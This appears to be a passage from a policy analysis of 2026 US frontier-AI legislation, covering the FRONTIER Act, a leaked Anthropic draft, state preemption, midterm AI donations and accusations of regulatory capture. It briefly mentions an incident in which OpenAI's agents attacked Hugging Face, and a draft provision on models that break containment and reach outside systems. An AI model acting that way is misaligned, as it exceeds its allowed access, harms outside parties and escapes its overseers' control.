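Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days and a final one for up to 90 days, renewable only on a new finding of danger. The secretary would have to justify the order in a hearing. A developer that violated it could have to pay up to $10 million a day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The heaviest duties would fall on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

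The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives fraud slightly more attention, including theft by false pretence among the crimes a model might commit by itself. But the $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident, so an ordinary scam would hardly ever qualify, and a scam in which a criminal directed the model would fall outside this category because a human was involved. The bill would also bar other federal officials from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would leave states free to apply general laws, protect minors and regulate how businesses use AI.

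Some opponents of broad preemption want a division similar to Anthropic's, which leaves most present-day harms to other laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, thinks states should handle fraud, deepfakes and children's safety while the federal government handles catastrophic risks, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. But Fiefia also wants Utah to make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents, and Anthropic's draft could displace those requirements.

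Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft reasonable and said no other leading laboratory had done as much, but he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. He was also surprised that evaluators wouldn't need licences, since they could compete for customers by offering the easiest audits. His institute had called a predecessor of the FRONTIER Act the best attempt yet, but said Congress shouldn't pass it as written and asked for narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Anthropic's draft moved toward weaker federal powers instead.

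Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought the draft would protect people from catastrophe less than existing law does. According to his analysis, which thezvi published with Bullock's, the Commerce Department would have to show that no alternative could prevent the disaster, and the court would weigh the harm to the developer without deferring to the department. The draft also appeared to stop states from suspending models themselves. This matters in practice because eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to halt further testing of its advanced models until it has adequate safeguards.

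Anthropic had good reason to fear giving the executive branch an emergency power. Four months after its dispute with the Pentagon, the government forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Bullock acknowledged that a president who disliked a company could abuse the powers Anthropic had weakened. But that risk doesn't explain why the draft restricts state courts, which the president doesn't control.

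### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, responded to the leak in a statement that thezvi reproduced. He said the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices for discussion, and that it didn't contain everything Anthropic wanted. He agreed that parts needed work. Anthropic planned to revise the section on state laws so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model.

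Cimino defended the threshold by saying it came from California's law, SB 53. It did, but SB 53 uses the threshold to define which risks companies must plan for, and gives California no special power to suspend a model. Anthropic's draft also uses it to limit when a model can be stopped. The FRONTIER Act does the same, so Anthropic can fairly say its threshold wasn't unusual in Congress.

He also said that additions made since the summer's incidents would let a court halt a model that a company used only internally, and would require developers to report a model that broke containment and reached outside systems. These additions partly address the complaint that an attack like the one on Hugging Face wouldn't trigger anything because it caused too little damage. Cimino said OpenAI would have had to report that attack, though the government probably couldn't have suspended the model.

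In June, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI laws before setting federal standards (The American Bazaar, 2026), and this is the hardest thing to reconcile with the draft. Anthropic said in its framework that a federal law should displace state law only if it at least matched the framework's strongest measures. Alex Bores, the former New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, said the draft failed that test and was weaker in some places than existing state laws. Cimino still said that preemption should be narrow and come only with a strong federal standard.

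By then, many groups were asking for more. In a letter to the Senate, published on 16 September by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they asked for binding standards set by the government and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The signatories included the Center for AI Safety's political arm and the Future of Life Institute, which campaign on extinction, as well as Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, which deal with harms to consumers and children. Their agreement suggests that the dispute over preemption is more between the companies and everybody else than between groups concerned with different harms.

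### Money in the 2026 elections

Two groups of donors from the AI industry spent heavily on opposite sides of the midterm elections. Gold (2025) reports in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that Leading the Future wants one federal framework instead of state rules, the position the industry and the Trump administration favoured. Public First supports candidates who want stricter regulation.

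OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave Leading the Future $25 million, according to figures from The Intercept cited in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave about $50 million. Brockman pulled out of a further $25 million donation in September, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. He was spending his own money, so the donations don't prove what OpenAI wanted, but employees and legislators could reasonably draw conclusions from them.

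Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, part of the Public First network, in February 2026. The company apparently gave more later, since Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Anthropic gave half of the $80 million the group had raised.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Reported spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
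| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |
| Spending on Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The results in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. They don't show which side's money was more persuasive. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would probably have won without it, and it lost most of its riskier bets. Public First outspent its opponents almost two to one in Bores's race and lost. Both groups focused mostly on primaries and largely stayed out of the general election, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Democrats won widely that November for many reasons besides AI.

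The choice of candidates is better evidence of the donors' aims. Public First helped to elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of Colorado's 2024 AI law, which mainly addressed discrimination in decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. An industry donor who wanted legislators to forget about biased decisions would be unlikely to help send one of that law's sponsors to Congress. Still, the group may have backed Rutinel simply because he was willing to regulate AI, and Anthropic didn't necessarily choose him.

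Meta set up its own political group, partly to fight state regulation of AI. The company put $65 million into politics for the midterms and then withdrew $25 million of it, according to a journalist thezvi quoted. Meta may have changed its mind about regulation, or association with the AI industry may have become a liability for candidates.

### OpenAI's call for rules and the White House accord

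In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. It also asked the government to protect developers' freedom to train models on copyrighted work. Both requests are consistent with self-protection, since the first would have spared the company from safety rules and the second from a present-day cost.

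On 9 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, so this was a real change of position, but it came less than two months after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. By then, OpenAI probably faced stricter state laws or court orders if Congress did nothing, and a single national standard might have been the least burdensome outcome for it. It would be hard to tell that self-interest from a sincere change of mind until a particular bill came close to passing.

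Later that month, OpenAI and five other companies signed the White House accord. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee safety. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. We can infer little about the companies' motives from their signatures, because signing required almost no sacrifice and Meta and Nvidia signed too. The accord might even make a law less likely, if legislators decide that the companies are already supervising themselves.

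### The capture charge

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". He blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. He was making claims about both Anthropic's motive and the laws' effect on its smaller rivals.

The claim about effect can be checked against the bills, which mostly contradict it. Amodei replied that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic's own framework and the FRONTIER Act also impose their main duties only on large developers. A typical start-up that builds a product on another company's model would have few or no duties under any of the three. The burden would fall mostly on Anthropic and competitors such as OpenAI and Google, which can afford it.

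A company just above the threshold could still be at a disadvantage to much larger ones. If compliance cost a hypothetical $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million but only 0.02% for one earning $50 billion. Fixed costs like this are a common reason why large companies tolerate regulation that their smaller competitors fear.

Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, has made a milder form of the capture charge. A mild version can hold even if companies have no plan to stoke fear. They can believe every warning they give and still propose rules that suit them, because they know their own business best and legislators need their expertise. Karpf makes this kind of charge in complaining that Amodei's proposals would hold rivals to Anthropic's existing practices.

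The milder charge fits the draft bill better than Sacks's does. Anthropic's draft sets duties the company could easily meet, lets developers choose and pay their evaluators, and limits when anyone could stop a model. These provisions would help OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic, so they protect large developers from the government rather than Anthropic from its competitors.

### The explanations company by company

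xAI matches the prediction of deflection most closely, although critics rarely make it their main example. Musk supported SB 1047, a bill about catastrophes. His company later sued over Colorado's law on biased decisions, which Colorado replaced in May 2026 with a milder one before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But Musk has also campaigned for years against what he considers left-wing bias in AI, so he had a political reason to dislike a law on discrimination that has nothing to do with distraction.

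| Company | Deflection | Capture | Self-protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weak: would leave child protection and liability to the states | Partial: favours duties it can already meet, but exempts small firms | Partial: limits the power to stop models, but backed SB 53 and funds supporters of stricter rules |
| OpenAI | Partial: fits its lobbying in Europe but not its opposition to SB 1047 | Weak: little sign that it sought rules to burden rivals | Strong until September 2026, less clear since |
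| Google | Weak: opposed SB 1047 | Weak | Fairly strong, but mostly from SB 1047 and its trade association |
| Meta | Weak: opposed SB 1047 and funded opposition to state rules | Weak | Strong |
| xAI | Fairly strong: supported SB 1047 and sued over Colorado's law | Weak | Partial: the lawsuit fits but support for SB 1047 doesn't |

These scores are judgments about incomplete records, and a company's silence on a bill doesn't mean it did nothing. Even so, they make it unlikely that the whole industry follows a single strategy. Self-protection explains most of what OpenAI, Google and Meta have done. Anthropic has accepted more regulation than they have, but its draft shows that it also wants to limit the government's power over it.

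### Congress by December

Congress had passed no law on the safety of advanced AI models by early December 2026. In September, senators were discussing a bill that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also let the government block unsafe models, but it would override state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

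The two lead negotiators, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, hadn't agreed by the end of the month. Cruz said any committee action would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Congress passed a large bill to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure projects. The House approved it on 1 December by 249 votes to 176, and President Trump had said he would sign it. The bill sets deadlines for environmental reviews and limits lawsuits against projects, according to HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026). AI developers could benefit because their data centres need a great deal of electricity, though the bill is not an AI law. An earlier version also required the federal energy regulator to protect other customers from the costs of supplying those data centres, according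 to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. Trahan has begun rewriting the FRONTIER Act for the new Congress. Her outline of 19 November would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she also wanted more incident reporting and audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, hadn't agreed to the changes.

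Trahan's version would give companies a federal standard without exempting them from stricter state laws. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they want binding national rules, but supporting this bill would mean giving up the protection from state laws that each has previously sought.
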